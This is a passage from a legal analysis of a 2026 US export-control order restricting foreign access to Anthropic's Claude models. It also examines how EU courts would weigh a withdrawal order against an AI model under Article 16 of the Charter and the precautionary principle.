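The second provision, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets the bureau demand a licence without this process when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Such a risk could justify requiring a licence for Chinese users, but it is much harder to see how it justifies requiring one for a Canadian programmer.

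The government would answer that the provision also covers diversion, in which someone in a friendly country passes the item on. This argument is serious when applied to a hosted model, since users can disguise their location and accounts can change hands. Semafor reports that American officials worried that Mythos had reached partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using that finding to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

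Neither provision therefore supports the whole order alone, but each covers a gap in the other. The statutory provision depends on a prior identification process, which section 744.22(b) does not require. Section 744.22(b) is tied to a list of hostile countries, while the statutory provision is not.

### Whether a model is "technology"

Both provisions also apply only if the Claude models are something the export rules control. The most likely category is "technology", which ECRA defines as information necessary for developing, producing or using another item. The blueprint of a missile engine is technology because people need it to build the engine. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify any item for which the Claude models are necessary.

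The government had come close to treating AI models this way in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the control list. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. The rule controlled only the weights, whereas the June 2026 letter named the models themselves.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework "facially plausible" and separates three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the model's dangerous answers, and any access to the running model. The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But customers of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might need to fix the problem that worried the government. It would also stop Anthropic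 from sending copies to data centres abroad without a licence.

The government would have a stronger argument for restricting dangerous answers. If a model writes working code for breaking into a computer system, that code may be information necessary for developing or using a cyberattack tool that the rules already control. The answer also reaches the user, so there is less doubt that something has been exported. But most answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks. To justify banning all of them, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, which Anthropic disputed.

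The word "necessary" is also a problem for the government. Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 found in the Amazon test. If so, a challenger could argue that Fable 5 was not necessary to find them.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

If a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a contract, the weights stay on the server and only a reply crosses the border. The government would have to either show that the reply itself is controlled technology or argue that letting the lawyer use the model counts as exporting the model.

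The regulations' "deemed export" rule might help the government. Under it, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. An engineer who shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague in California has legally exported them to China. If the Canadian lawyer moved to Chicago and asked the same question there, the government would have to call the reply a "release" of the model for the rule to apply.

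The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the most detailed case against that reading. It relies partly on a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that a release must actually reveal the technology and potential access is not enough. A person who chats with Fable 5 sees none of its weights, architecture or source code.

The government would likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but excludes object code, the version that a computer runs. It does so even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover source code from object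 code through slow, difficult work. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not turn every conversation with a model into a release.

The comparison between distilling a model and studying a program's object code is good but imperfect. Someone distilling a model doesn't need to recover the original weights, because different weights with similar abilities are just as useful. Distillation may therefore reveal more of what makes a model valuable than studying object code reveals about a program. But distillation requires a great many questions, and the order covered even a user who asked only one question.

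The department's past statements make its position harder to defend. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules if the user received no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. The government could argue that the opinions concerned ordinary business software, which does not write attack code for its users. That is a reasonable ground for changing the policy, but the bureau had not announced a change before it sent the letter.

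Congress also seems to have thought that existing law did not give the bureau power over foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that power. The bill was still pending when the controls on the Claude models ended. It is not conclusive evidence that the bureau lacked the power, because legislators sometimes pass laws to settle a doubt.

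Rozenshtein also considers it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export, so he disagrees with the *Harvard Law Review* essay less than it first appears. Both accept that the law covers the weights but doubt that it covers everyone who sends a prompt. If a court interpreted the rules in the ordinary way, without special deference, the challenger would probably win on this point.

A weaker argument against the order is that the regulations exempt software that has been widely disseminated, which the essay presents as a plausible defense for Anthropic. But a company that says its users never receive the model can't easily also say that it has published the model to them. The exemption fits an open-weight model much better, so an export order of this kind would be legally weakest if it targeted one.

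### Other powers the government might have used

The sanctions power is broader in some respects. The Treasury has already used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to restrict the supply of certain cloud services to Russia, so it would not have to describe access to a model as the export of an item. But to protect the free exchange of ideas, IEEPA forbids controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

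The bureau could also put models on the control list openly. Mayer Brown suggests that it could use a holding category for newly controlled items and publish technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which models were covered. That would answer the complaint that Lutnick had singled out one company, but only the courts or Congress can settle whether using a listed model over the internet is an export.

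### Why a doubtful order might still survive

A company that challenges an American agency normally relies on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets judges set aside a decision that is arbitrary, rests on too little evidence or misreads a statute. But the U.S. Code's *§4821. Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts everything the department does under ECRA, with narrow exceptions, from the APA's sections on rulemaking and judicial review.

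A challenger can still ask for ultra vires review, in which a judge decides whether an agency acted beyond its powers. In the FedEx case, the company wanted the judges to apply this review much as they would apply the APA, but they refused. A challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory". The judges called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. The Supreme Court was equally strict in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, a 2025 case about nuclear waste.

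The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how much this standard favours the department. The department had restricted exports to Changji, a company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, China, because it concluded that the company used forced labour. Changji argued that the relevant section of ECRA allowed these restrictions for reasons such as weapons and terrorism, and did not mention human rights. The court replied that another section lets the department take any other action necessary to carry out the Act, unless the law prohibits it. It also said that judges owe the government extra deference on national security and foreign policy.

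Much of the case against the Claude order looks weaker after *Changji*. The court doubted that ultra vires review covers an agency's breach of its own regulations. The 2016 rule on releases, the exclusion of object code and the list of countries in section 744.22 all come from regulations, and the cloud opinions are only guidance. The court also gave no weight to a bill, cited by the plaintiff, that would have added human rights to the section in question, even though both houses of Congress had passed versions of it. The Remote Access Security Act had passed only one house, so it seems unlikely to carry more weight.

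The judges also refused to examine whether the facts supported the listing. A court following *Changji* would therefore not consider whether the bypass in Fable 5 was serious. European courts review the facts far more closely. The titanium dioxide case was decided on the ground that the assessment had left out relevant factors, which an American challenger under ECRA could not argue.

The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* doesn't help much either. It requires judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. But the Court based that duty on the APA's section on judicial review, a section that ECRA excludes.

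Two statutory arguments would remain. The first is that ECRA gives the department power over exports, re-exports and transfers, and that answering a prompt is none of these. But ECRA does not expressly exempt remote access, and a court applying *Changji* would want something close to an express exemption. The second is that the department skipped the process for identifying emerging technologies. ECRA itself requires that process, so the exemption from the APA does not remove it. Skipping a step that Congress required looks more like a clear violation than stretching a definition does. Even then, the government could fall back on section 744.22(b) and on its general power to carry out ECRA.

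Courts can also still hear constitutional claims. In the FedEx case, the trial court considered a claim that strict liability violated due process and rejected it on the merits. A provider could similarly claim that it was denied a hearing or that the order violated its freedom of speech. On the statutory claims alone, a judge in Washington would probably have refused to suspend the June order, even if the judge doubted that access to a model is an export.

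If the provider in the invented case were American, the same kind of letter could cut off all forty million European users in one evening. EU courts could not annul the letter. Some of the 3,000 firms might sue in Washington, but the judges would not review the evidence, so the bypass's 30% success rate would hardly matter. Firms based in Europe would also struggle to bring constitutional claims, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution.

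### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated instead of challenging it in court, although it was already fighting the government over its designation as a supply-chain risk. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued over the order in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Legion, a company in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models.

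Legion was well placed to show that the order had harmed it. It is an American company, but its software team includes Canadians who work from Canada, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Those developers would have lost access even if Anthropic could have kept serving Americans. Legion called the harm "existential" and argued that it could never make up what it lost to competitors during a suspension. It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement until judgment.

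According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond what ECRA, IEEPA and the APA allow. The APA claim faced the most obvious obstacle, because section 4821 excludes it. Legion might have replied that the exclusion does not apply because restricting access to a model is not a function under ECRA. FedEx had made a similar argument in a footnote, and the D.C. Circuit dismissed it as another version of the claim that the department had exceeded its powers. But the judges noted that FedEx's argument did not depend on the meaning of the word "functions", so a later challenger could still make an argument based on that meaning.

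Legion argued that IEEPA protected Fable 5 and its answers as informational materials, but Lutnick had not relied on IEEPA. The claim that the order exceeded ECRA was the most substantial of the three, and it would have had to meet the strict standard from *Changji*.

The court never ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its lawyers' account in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The Commerce Department did not have to persuade a judge that answering a prompt is an export, and no ruling prevents it from sending a similar letter to another company.

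## Freedom to conduct a business under the EU Charter

Even if the Commission had the power to order a model off the market, the provider could argue that the order violated its fundamental rights, mainly the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16 of the Charter. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) often hears this claim but seldom accepts it. However, it has objected to an order with no time limit and to a power with vague conditions, and an order against an AI model could have both problems.

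### What Article 16 protects

Article 16 covers the freedom to carry on an economic activity, freedom of contract and free competition. For an AI company, that means offering a model to the public, choosing customers and prices, and competing with other developers. A withdrawal order clearly restricts these freedoms, so the parties would argue mainly about whether the Commission could justify the restriction.

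Other human rights catalogues do not list the freedom to conduct a business separately and usually treat it as part of the right to property, according to Eurac Research, a research centre in Italy. Eurac also reports a suggestion that conservatives demanded Article 16 in return for accepting a right to strike. The first full draft of the Charter, in July 2000, recognised the freedom without qualification. After objections, the drafters added that it must be exercised "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices".

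The Court still tests laws against Article 16, although those words, taken literally, would allow any lawful regulation to override the freedom. Because the wording is qualified, the Court accepts more interference with this freedom than with most other rights. It also holds that judges must consider the freedom in relation to its "social function", a phrase that goes back to a 1974 judgment and that the Court has never defined. Roughly, it means that a business affects the people around it, so authorities may restrict it for their sake.

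### How lightly the Court usually reviews

The leading case is the CJEU's *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013). Sky had bought exclusive rights to show Europa League football in Austria, and spent several million euros a year on the licence and production. The public broadcaster ORF wanted to use short clips in its news and had agreed to pay €700 a minute. But an EU directive limited Sky's charge to the extra cost of giving ORF access to its satellite signal, which was zero.

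The Court agreed that the directive interfered with Sky's freedom to choose its customers and prices. It upheld the directive anyway, holding that authorities may make a "broad range of interventions" in business for the public interest. Higher fees would have been milder for Sky, but they might have stopped poorer broadcasters from asking for clips. The directive also limited the harm to Sky by restricting clips to 90 seconds and allowing them only in general news programmes.

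The CJEU applied even lighter review in *Lidl v Freistaat Sachsen* (2016). An EU regulation required a price on every pack of fresh chicken, but the supermarket chain displayed the price on its shelves. The Court accepted that relabelling could be expensive, but held that the legislature "could legitimately consider" shelf prices less effective because packs differ in weight. It did not ask for evidence that shoppers had been confused.

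In *Verband Sozialer Wettbewerb eV v PB Vi Goods GmbH* (November 2025), the CJEU rejected a challenge to a rule that only a spirit with at least 37.5% alcohol may be called gin. A German company, which sold a drink named Virgin Gin Alkoholfrei, argued that nobody would expect it to contain alcohol. The Court replied that buyers might still be mistaken about how the company made the drink. It said it would overturn a farm policy measure of this kind only if the measure was "manifestly inappropriate" for its aim.

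These rulings weigh against a provider, but they are not close precedents for a withdrawal, because all three companies could stay in business with the same product. Sky kept broadcasting football, Lidl kept selling chicken, and the German company could sell the same drink under another name. The three companies also challenged general rules that applied to everyone in their position. An order against a single model is a decision about one company, so the provider can insist that the Commission justify it on the facts of that case.

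The Court has accepted heavier burdens too. When a volcanic eruption in Iceland grounded flights in 2010, Ryanair objected to paying for a stranded passenger's meals and hotel. The Court ruled in 2013 that protecting consumers could justify even substantial financial losses for some companies. Preventing cyberattacks seems at least as important as caring for stranded passengers.

*Freedom to Conduct a Business Before the CJEU*, a set of slides by Horvat, a member of the General Court's staff, divides the cases into a deferential group and a strict one. The deferential group includes cases on public health, gambling, advertising and air passengers' rights. A safety order against an AI model would probably belong there too.

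### Why Scarlet won and UPC Telekabel lost

Scarlet, a Belgian internet provider, won one of the few clear victories under Article 16. SABAM, which collects royalties for musicians, had obtained an order requiring Scarlet to stop its customers from sharing copyrighted music. To comply, Scarlet would have had to filter all its customers' traffic indefinitely and at its own expense, to protect both existing songs and songs not yet written.

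In *Scarlet v SABAM* (2011), the CJEU found that an order seriously infringed Scarlet's freedom to conduct its business because it would have required the company to install a "complicated, costly, permanent computer system". The Court held that the order did not strike a fair balance between copyright and that freedom. The order also threatened customers' privacy and might have blocked lawful files. Apart from Article 16, EU law already forbade authorities to make internet providers monitor everything their customers sent.

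Three years later, however, the Court of Justice held that EU law allowed a blocking order that left the internet provider free to choose its method. Film companies wanted the Austrian provider UPC Telekabel to block kino.to, a website that offered their films without permission. As EU Law Radar's *Case C-314/12, UPC Telekabel Wien* recounts, a lower court had told the company which technical measures to use, but an appeal court said it must be free to choose them. Under the order the Court of Justice accepted, UPC Telekabel could pick the method that suited its resources and avoid a penalty by showing that it had taken all reasonable measures.

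The order against Scarlet prescribed an expensive system that would monitor all its customers indefinitely. The order against UPC Telekabel concerned one website and let the company choose how to block it. Both orders were meant to protect copyright, so the importance of that aim does not explain the different results.

In the hypothetical case, the Commission could require the provider to stop the bypass from working but let the provider decide how. The provider might retrain the model, add a filter or restrict security work to verified customers. This would resemble the order in *UPC Telekabel*, provided the Commission did not demand that the bypass never work. If it did, the provider might be unable to comply and would need the defence that it had done everything reasonable.

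A withdrawal order leaves the provider no such choice. It also stops every customer's lawful uses, much as Scarlet's filter might have blocked lawful files. But unlike installing that filter, switching off a hosted model is technically simple, so the cost is lost sales. The order would also protect people from cyberattacks, whereas the one against Scarlet protected royalties. An unlimited withdrawal would be easier to challenge under *Scarlet* than a suspension that ended once the provider had closed the bypass.

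### Vague powers after *AGET Iraklis*

A provider's best argument under Article 16 may be that the emergency power is too vague. The provider would rely on *AGET Iraklis* (C-201/15), a 2016 case in which a Greek cement maker controlled by the French group Lafarge wanted to close a plant. Greek law let the labour minister refuse to authorise mass redundancies after considering the labour market, the company's situation and the interests of the national economy.

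The CJEU accepted that a state may require approval for mass redundancies to protect workers, but found this law incompatible with Article 16 and with EU companies' freedom to set up in other member states. The interests of the national economy could not justify the restriction because that aim was purely economic. The other two criteria were legitimate but so general that employers could not tell when the minister might refuse approval. The right to go to court did not solve this, since judges had no precise criteria either.

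Article 93 of the AI Act looks vulnerable to the same objection. Its only condition for a withdrawal is that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", whereas the Greek minister had a list of factors to consider. A provider could argue that it cannot know whether a 30% success rate for one bypass is enough for a withdrawal, or whether the threshold is 5% or 80%.

The Commission would reply that the Act's aims, such as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, clarify what "necessary" means. It would add that *AGET Iraklis* concerned a national law that obstructed business between member states, whereas the Court usually gives the EU legislature more discretion. These are good answers, but a provider still could not tell from them how much risk is too much.

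The Court would probably not strike down Article 93 for vagueness. It could instead interpret the article as requiring a specific and serious risk, which would keep the power valid but make it harder to use. The Commission could prepare for this by publishing criteria in advance. Meeting the conditions in Article 5(3) of its July regulation would also help, since companies can learn more from them about when the Commission may act.

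### Whether a ban on one model destroys the essence of the freedom

No public interest can justify violating the essence of a Charter right, so a provider might argue that a withdrawal order violates the essence of its freedom to conduct a business. This will be very difficult to show if the provider can still sell other models. In *Sky*, the CJEU found the core of the freedom intact because the directive did not stop the company from carrying on its business as such. The gin ruling used similar reasoning, and in *AGET Iraklis* the Court noted that Greek law did not entirely exclude redundancies. A developer that loses its newest model but still offers three older ones is clearly still carrying on its business.

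A firm with only one model has a better argument, since a withdrawal would end all its sales in the European Union. It could cite *Alemo-Herron*, a 2013 case about a less severe restriction. A private company had taken over leisure services from a London council, along with the staff. Their contracts tied their pay to future agreements negotiated by a public-sector body, and the company could not take part in the negotiations. The Court held that this was liable to affect the "very essence" of the company's freedom to conduct a business.

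O'Connor (2024), in *Business Freedoms and Fundamental Rights in European Union Law*, criticises the Court for never explaining where that essence begins. He finds that its other rulings set a much higher bar, requiring a measure to practically extinguish the right before it breaches the essence. He also discusses the distinction between a measure that destroys a right for everyone who holds it and one that destroys it only for the company in court. If only the first kind breaches the essence, a firm's dependence on a single model is irrelevant, because other developers can still sell theirs.

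A court would have a practical reason to take that view. If withdrawing a firm's only model violated the essence of its freedom, the Commission could never withdraw it, even if the model helped people make biological weapons. Large developers could then protect every model from withdrawal by setting up a separate company for each one. The Court is very unlikely to accept that result.

The firm could also return to the market with a repaired model, so a suspension would leave the essence of its freedom to conduct a business intact. A permanent ban on the company developing any model would be more serious, but Article 93 gives the Commission no such power. The single-model firm should still tell the judges if it faces bankruptcy, because that threat counts when they weigh the order's harm against its benefits.

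### Property and trade secrets

Providers would probably add a claim under Article 17, which protects property. It requires fair compensation when authorities take someone's possessions, but not automatically when they regulate how the owner uses them. A withdrawal looks like regulation of use, since the provider keeps the weights and can run the model for customers elsewhere. A deletion order comes much closer to a taking because it destroys the weights.

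Lost sales are a weak basis for a property claim under Article 17. The CJEU held in *Sky* that the article does not protect "mere commercial interests or opportunities", which would usually include future subscriptions. Sky's broadcasting rights did have a value of their own, but the company still lost on this point. It had signed its contract in August 2009, after the EU rule on short news reports entered into force, so it could not claim an established right to charge more than the rule allowed.

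The Commission could use the same reasoning against AI companies. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so anyone who released a model after that date knew the Commission would be able to withdraw it. But the analogy is imperfect because the broadcasting rule set exactly what Sky could charge, whereas the AI Act allows a provider to sell its model unless the Commission decides otherwise.

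Solicitors Journal's *Defining possession in the European Court of Justice* explains that a limit built into a right from the start may not engage Article 17 at all, while a later restriction on using the property does. A court could avoid this problem by assuming that the model's weights are property and going straight to whether the order is proportionate.

The provider's intellectual property, which Article 17 mentions separately, is not absolutely protected either. The CJEU stressed in *Scarlet* that nothing in the Charter makes intellectual property "inviolable" and that courts must balance it against other rights.

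It is less clear whether Article 17 also covers trade secrets. EU legislation protects them against theft and misuse but does not give their owner an exclusive right to the information. In any case, withdrawing a model does not reveal how it works, so a trade secret claim would fit better if the Commission demanded the weights or source code for testing and the provider feared a leak. A provider that had published its weights could hardly claim they were secret, though its training methods might still be.

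### Foreign providers and European customers

A provider based outside the European Union can probably rely on Article 16. During the drafting of the Charter, centre-right members proposed a right for "every citizen of the Union" to set up a business, but the final text has no such restriction. In 2017 the Court rejected a claim under Articles 16 and 17 by Rosneft, a Russian oil company challenging EU sanctions, because the sanctions were proportionate. It did not suggest that a Russian company had no such rights.

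An American AI company would therefore have a stronger position before the EU Court of Justice than a European company has in US courts, where foreign organisations operating abroad have no constitutional rights. But it could not necessarily use every argument in *AGET Iraklis*, because the freedom to set up in other member states belongs to companies formed under the law of a member state. An American parent without a European subsidiary would have to rely on the Charter.

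The provider's European customers also have rights under Article 16. Freedom of contract includes choosing whom to do business with, and the order would prevent the 3,000 firms in the invented case from buying the model they had chosen. But the Commission would address the order to the provider, and anyone else who wants a court to annul it must normally show that it concerns them directly and individually. EU courts interpret "individually" strictly, so being one of thousands of customers would probably not be enough.

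Customers could instead ask to intervene in the provider's case, which requires an interest in the result. The provider can also raise its customers' losses itself. In *Scarlet*, the judges considered internet users' rights to privacy and information although only the company was challenging the order. Businesses that depend on a model have different interests, but there is no obvious reason to ignore them. Their losses would add much more to the case if they needed six months to rebuild their products than if they could switch to a rival model within a day.

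### Too weak or too strong

Some people would like Article 16 to do more for companies. In his 2016 opinion in *AGET Iraklis*, Advocate General Wahl began from the premise that businesses must be free to run their affairs "as they see fit". Scholars who welcomed the new right had feared that its qualified wording would leave it with little effect. The poultry and gin rulings support that fear, since the Court accepted the authorities' reasons without asking for much proof.

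Other critics think the Court has already made the freedom too powerful. *Freedom to conduct a business and EU labour law* calls *AGET Iraklis* an "irretrievably bourgeois ruling" because it weakened states' power to prevent dismissals. These critics also object that almost any regulation now counts as an interference with a fundamental right, so the authority has to justify it. O'Connor thinks judges should interpret Article 16 together with social rights such as the right to work. He also cites Gill-Pedro, who argues that companies' freedom deserves protection only because it derives from individuals' freedom.

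Eurac Research finds such fears unjustified because the Court has hardly ever found a violation. Violations are rare overall, but the few exceptions matter a great deal to workers, who lost in both *Alemo-Herron* and *AGET Iraklis*. The Court has been much more willing to restrict business to protect consumers or public health. An order meant to stop cyberattacks is closer to the consumer and public health cases, so the labour rulings should not give an AI provider much confidence.

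## How much evidence of danger a court requires

The Commission would not have to prove that a model had harmed anyone before ordering it off the market. EU courts have upheld bans on beef, medicines and feed additives while scientists were unsure about the danger. But they have ruled against authorities that changed their minds without new data, or that had weaker evidence than the statute required. None of these cases involved software, so applying them to AI models is an inference.

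### What *Pfizer* requires

The main judgment on the precautionary principle is *Pfizer* (T-13/99), which the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, gave in 2002. Farmers were mixing small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin into animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to people, so that related antibiotics would stop working in hospitals. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued.

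The Council's evidence was far from complete. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, recounts that a Danish veterinary laboratory had warned about virginiamycin but accepted that the threat was not acute, because Danish doctors were not yet using that class of antibiotics. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that Denmark's data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats, with new evidence that resistance could pass from animals to people. The committee replied that the study added nothing new, and the Council imposed the ban anyway.

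The court upheld the ban. It held that an authority does not need conclusive evidence that a risk is real, but may not rely on "mere conjecture". The authority must first assess scientifically how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. This assessment must be as thorough as the urgency allows, according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). The authority then makes a political decision about how much risk society should accept. It has broad discretion, but may not insist on "zero risk".

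The Council could reject its own committee's advice only by giving reasons of at least the same scientific quality, and the court found that it had done so. The Council had relied on three studies of the link between feed and human resistance, and resistance is almost impossible to reverse once it has spread. In *Alpharma*, decided the same day, the court even accepted a ban on bacitracin zinc, an antibiotic that the committee had not examined. The Council already had the committee's opinions on other antibiotics and reports from international and national bodies. But the court stressed that an authority may act without its scientific committee's opinion only in exceptional circumstances.

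Courts applying *Pfizer* examine how an authority reached its decision more than whether the decision was right. Segnana supports this approach, arguing that only political bodies should decide whether society accepts an uncertain risk. An AI provider will therefore rarely win a case just by presenting experts who disagree with the Commission. It would do better to show that the Commission never made a proper assessment.

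### Bans upheld without proof of harm

The *Pfizer* judges relied on earlier rulings about BSE ("mad cow disease"), including C-157/96 and C-180/96. In March 1996 the British government's scientific advisers said that exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation for ten cases of a new and fatal human disease. A week later the Commission banned exports of British cattle and beef. The Court of Justice upheld the ban in 1998, although nobody had proved that infected beef had caused the human cases. It held that authorities may act before a health risk is fully apparent.

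These rulings support acting quickly, but the evidence behind the ban was unusually strong because a government's own experts had identified the probable cause of actual illnesses. The equivalent for AI would be a finding by experts that a model had probably helped people carry out actual attacks.

In *Acino* (C-269/13 P), the Commission could not identify any patients who had been harmed. In February 2010, German inspectors visited a factory in Visakhapatnam, India, that made the active ingredient of four Acino medicines containing clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots. They found about 70 rewritten manufacturing records and eight other serious breaches, including cleaning procedures that could not rule out contamination. *Important Judgement in the GMP World* reports that the inspectors still considered a recall unnecessary because they had no evidence that the medicines harmed patients.

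The Commission suspended sales of the medicines and ordered the withdrawal of batches already on the market. Acino argued that the breaches had not affected the medicines' quality, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Acino appeal rejected* (2014). The Court of Justice dismissed its appeal in April 2014. The Commission did not have to prove a specific risk to health, because a potential risk was enough. The Commission, not the inspectors, was responsible for deciding on a recall.

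The EU General Court explained this standard in more detail in *GE Healthcare v Commission* (2019), a case about Omniscan, a liquid that doctors inject to make MRI scans clearer. Studies had shown that gadolinium, the metal in it, stayed in the brain. Nobody had shown that it damaged the brain, even after what the company counted as 300 million doses of such products. The Commission had Omniscan's authorisation suspended in 2017, although the representatives of 12 member states had disagreed with the expert committee's opinion.

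The company argued that the Commission needed "solid and persuasive" evidence of harm. The court required only "serious and conclusive" evidence giving reasonable grounds to doubt that the product's benefits outweighed its risks. The word "conclusive" is misleading, because the evidence may leave the science uncertain. It has to establish good reasons for doubt, but not the harm itself.

The experts based their doubts on about fifty new studies and other evidence. Gadolinium had proved toxic when injected directly into rats' nervous systems. The type used in Omniscan also left ten times as much gadolinium in the brain as a rival type did. The court agreed that a lack of confirmed injuries did not prove the product safe, since the effects might be subtle and slow to appear. But it accepted this reasoning only because the experts also had positive evidence of a risk.

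In *cdVet Naturprodukte* (2024), the European Court of Justice did not require any evidence that the particular product was dangerous. cdVet sold a powder for dogs and cats that contained grapefruit extract. EU law bans unauthorised feed additives, and nobody had applied for authorisation of this extract during a seven-year transition period, so an authority in Lower Saxony banned the powder. The German court that heard the case saw no sign that the extract could harm anyone, since it was natural and its concentration was too low to detect.

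cdVet argued that a blanket ban violated Article 16 of the Charter, because it ignored the facts of each case. The Court of Justice found nothing to make the law invalid. It reasoned that an authority could hardly set a safe concentration without first assessing the additive, and that cdVet could still apply for authorisation and present its evidence then. The law made sellers prove that an additive was safe, and the Court accepted that choice.

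### Slimming pills and modified maize

The Commission lost *Artegodan* (T-74/00), a case about appetite suppressants. In 1996 it had accepted that the drugs' benefits outweighed their risks if patients took them for no more than three months. In March 2000 it ordered member states to withdraw them, because its scientific committee now thought that an anti-obesity drug should work in the long term.

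The Court of First Instance annulled the withdrawals in November 2002, as the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Joined Cases T-74/00* reports. National authorities had licensed the drugs, and the Commission had no power to order their withdrawal. The court added that it would have annulled the withdrawals even if the Commission had that power, because the Commission acknowledged using exactly the same medical data as in 1996, and a change in expert opinion without new data did not justify a withdrawal.

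In the meantime, Belgium had raised fears in 1997 that phentermine, one of the drugs, caused heart valve disorders. The committee could not rule this out but found no evidence for it, according to the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Gerot Pharmazeutika GmbH* (2001). The Commission therefore had a suspected risk and a new view of the drugs' benefits, but no new facts about either.

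On appeal, in *Commission v Artegodan & Ors* (2003), the European Court of Justice agreed that the Commission had lacked the power and did not rule on the evidence, so its judgment does not confirm the requirement of new data. But the EU General Court still applied that requirement to Omniscan, and the fifty new studies helped to satisfy it.

A provider could rely on *Artegodan* if the AI Office tested its model, closed the file and then sought a withdrawal a few months later based on the same tests. This argument would be weaker than the drug companies', because closing a file does not give the provider a licence. The Commission could also cite any new bypass as new data.

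The Court of Justice demanded stronger evidence in two cases about MON 810, a genetically modified maize that the Commission had authorised in 1998. In the first, summarised in InforMEA's *Monsanto SAS and Others v Ministre de l'Agriculture et de la Peche* (2011), France had suspended the use of the seeds and then banned planting them. The Court held that a member state taking emergency measures must show that the situation is urgent and likely to pose a clear and serious risk to health or the environment.

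The second case, the European Court of Justice's *Fidenato and Others* (2017), arose when Italy prosecuted three farmers for growing the maize after Italy had banned it. Italy had asked the Commission for an emergency ban in April 2013 and sent studies by two Italian research institutes. The Commission saw no urgency, but it asked the European Food Safety Authority to examine the studies. Italy banned the maize in July without waiting for the results. In September the authority found no new scientific evidence that justified emergency measures.

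The Court sided with the farmers. Under the law on modified food, neither the Commission nor a member state may take emergency measures, such as banning a crop, unless it is "evident" that the product is likely to pose a serious risk (European Court of Justice press release, 2017). Hogan Lovells' *ECJ sides with farmers on genetically modified crops* explains that a government cannot use the precautionary principle to relax that condition. Italy had some scientific studies to support its fears, but it lacked the kind of evidence the statute required.

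### Why the thresholds differ

The wording of each statute explains most of the difference. EU food law allows provisional measures when scientists have identified a "possibility of harmful effects". A medicine may lose its authorisation if its benefits no longer outweigh its risks. The emergency rule for genetically modified food requires a serious and evident risk. According to the European Court of Justice's summary (2017), the Advocate General in *Fidenato* described that rule as a specific form of the precautionary principle. On that view, the legislature has already decided how cautious authorities should be in an emergency, so authorities cannot use the general principle to act on less evidence.

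Prior approval also matters, mainly because it affects who has to prove what. Omniscan's authorisation gave its owner a right to keep selling it until the Commission established a legal ground for suspension. cdVet had no authorisation, so it would have had to prove that its additive was safe. Prior approval does not explain why a medicine can be taken off the market over a potential risk while modified maize cannot, because both products had passed a safety assessment before sale.

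The Court may have been stricter about the maize because France and Italy had acted on their own against a product approved for the whole EU. In *Fidenato* the Court wanted to avoid artificial differences in how countries treated the same risk, and said that the final assessment belonged to the Commission and the Council. This concern would not apply if the Commission ordered a model off the whole EU market.

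AI models do not fit neatly into any of these groups. The AI Act does not require the Commission to approve a general-purpose model before its release, so the provider has no authorisation to defend and no official finding that its model was safe. But the Commission would still have to build the case for a withdrawal itself. Unlike with cdVet's additive, it cannot leave the provider to prove that the model is safe.

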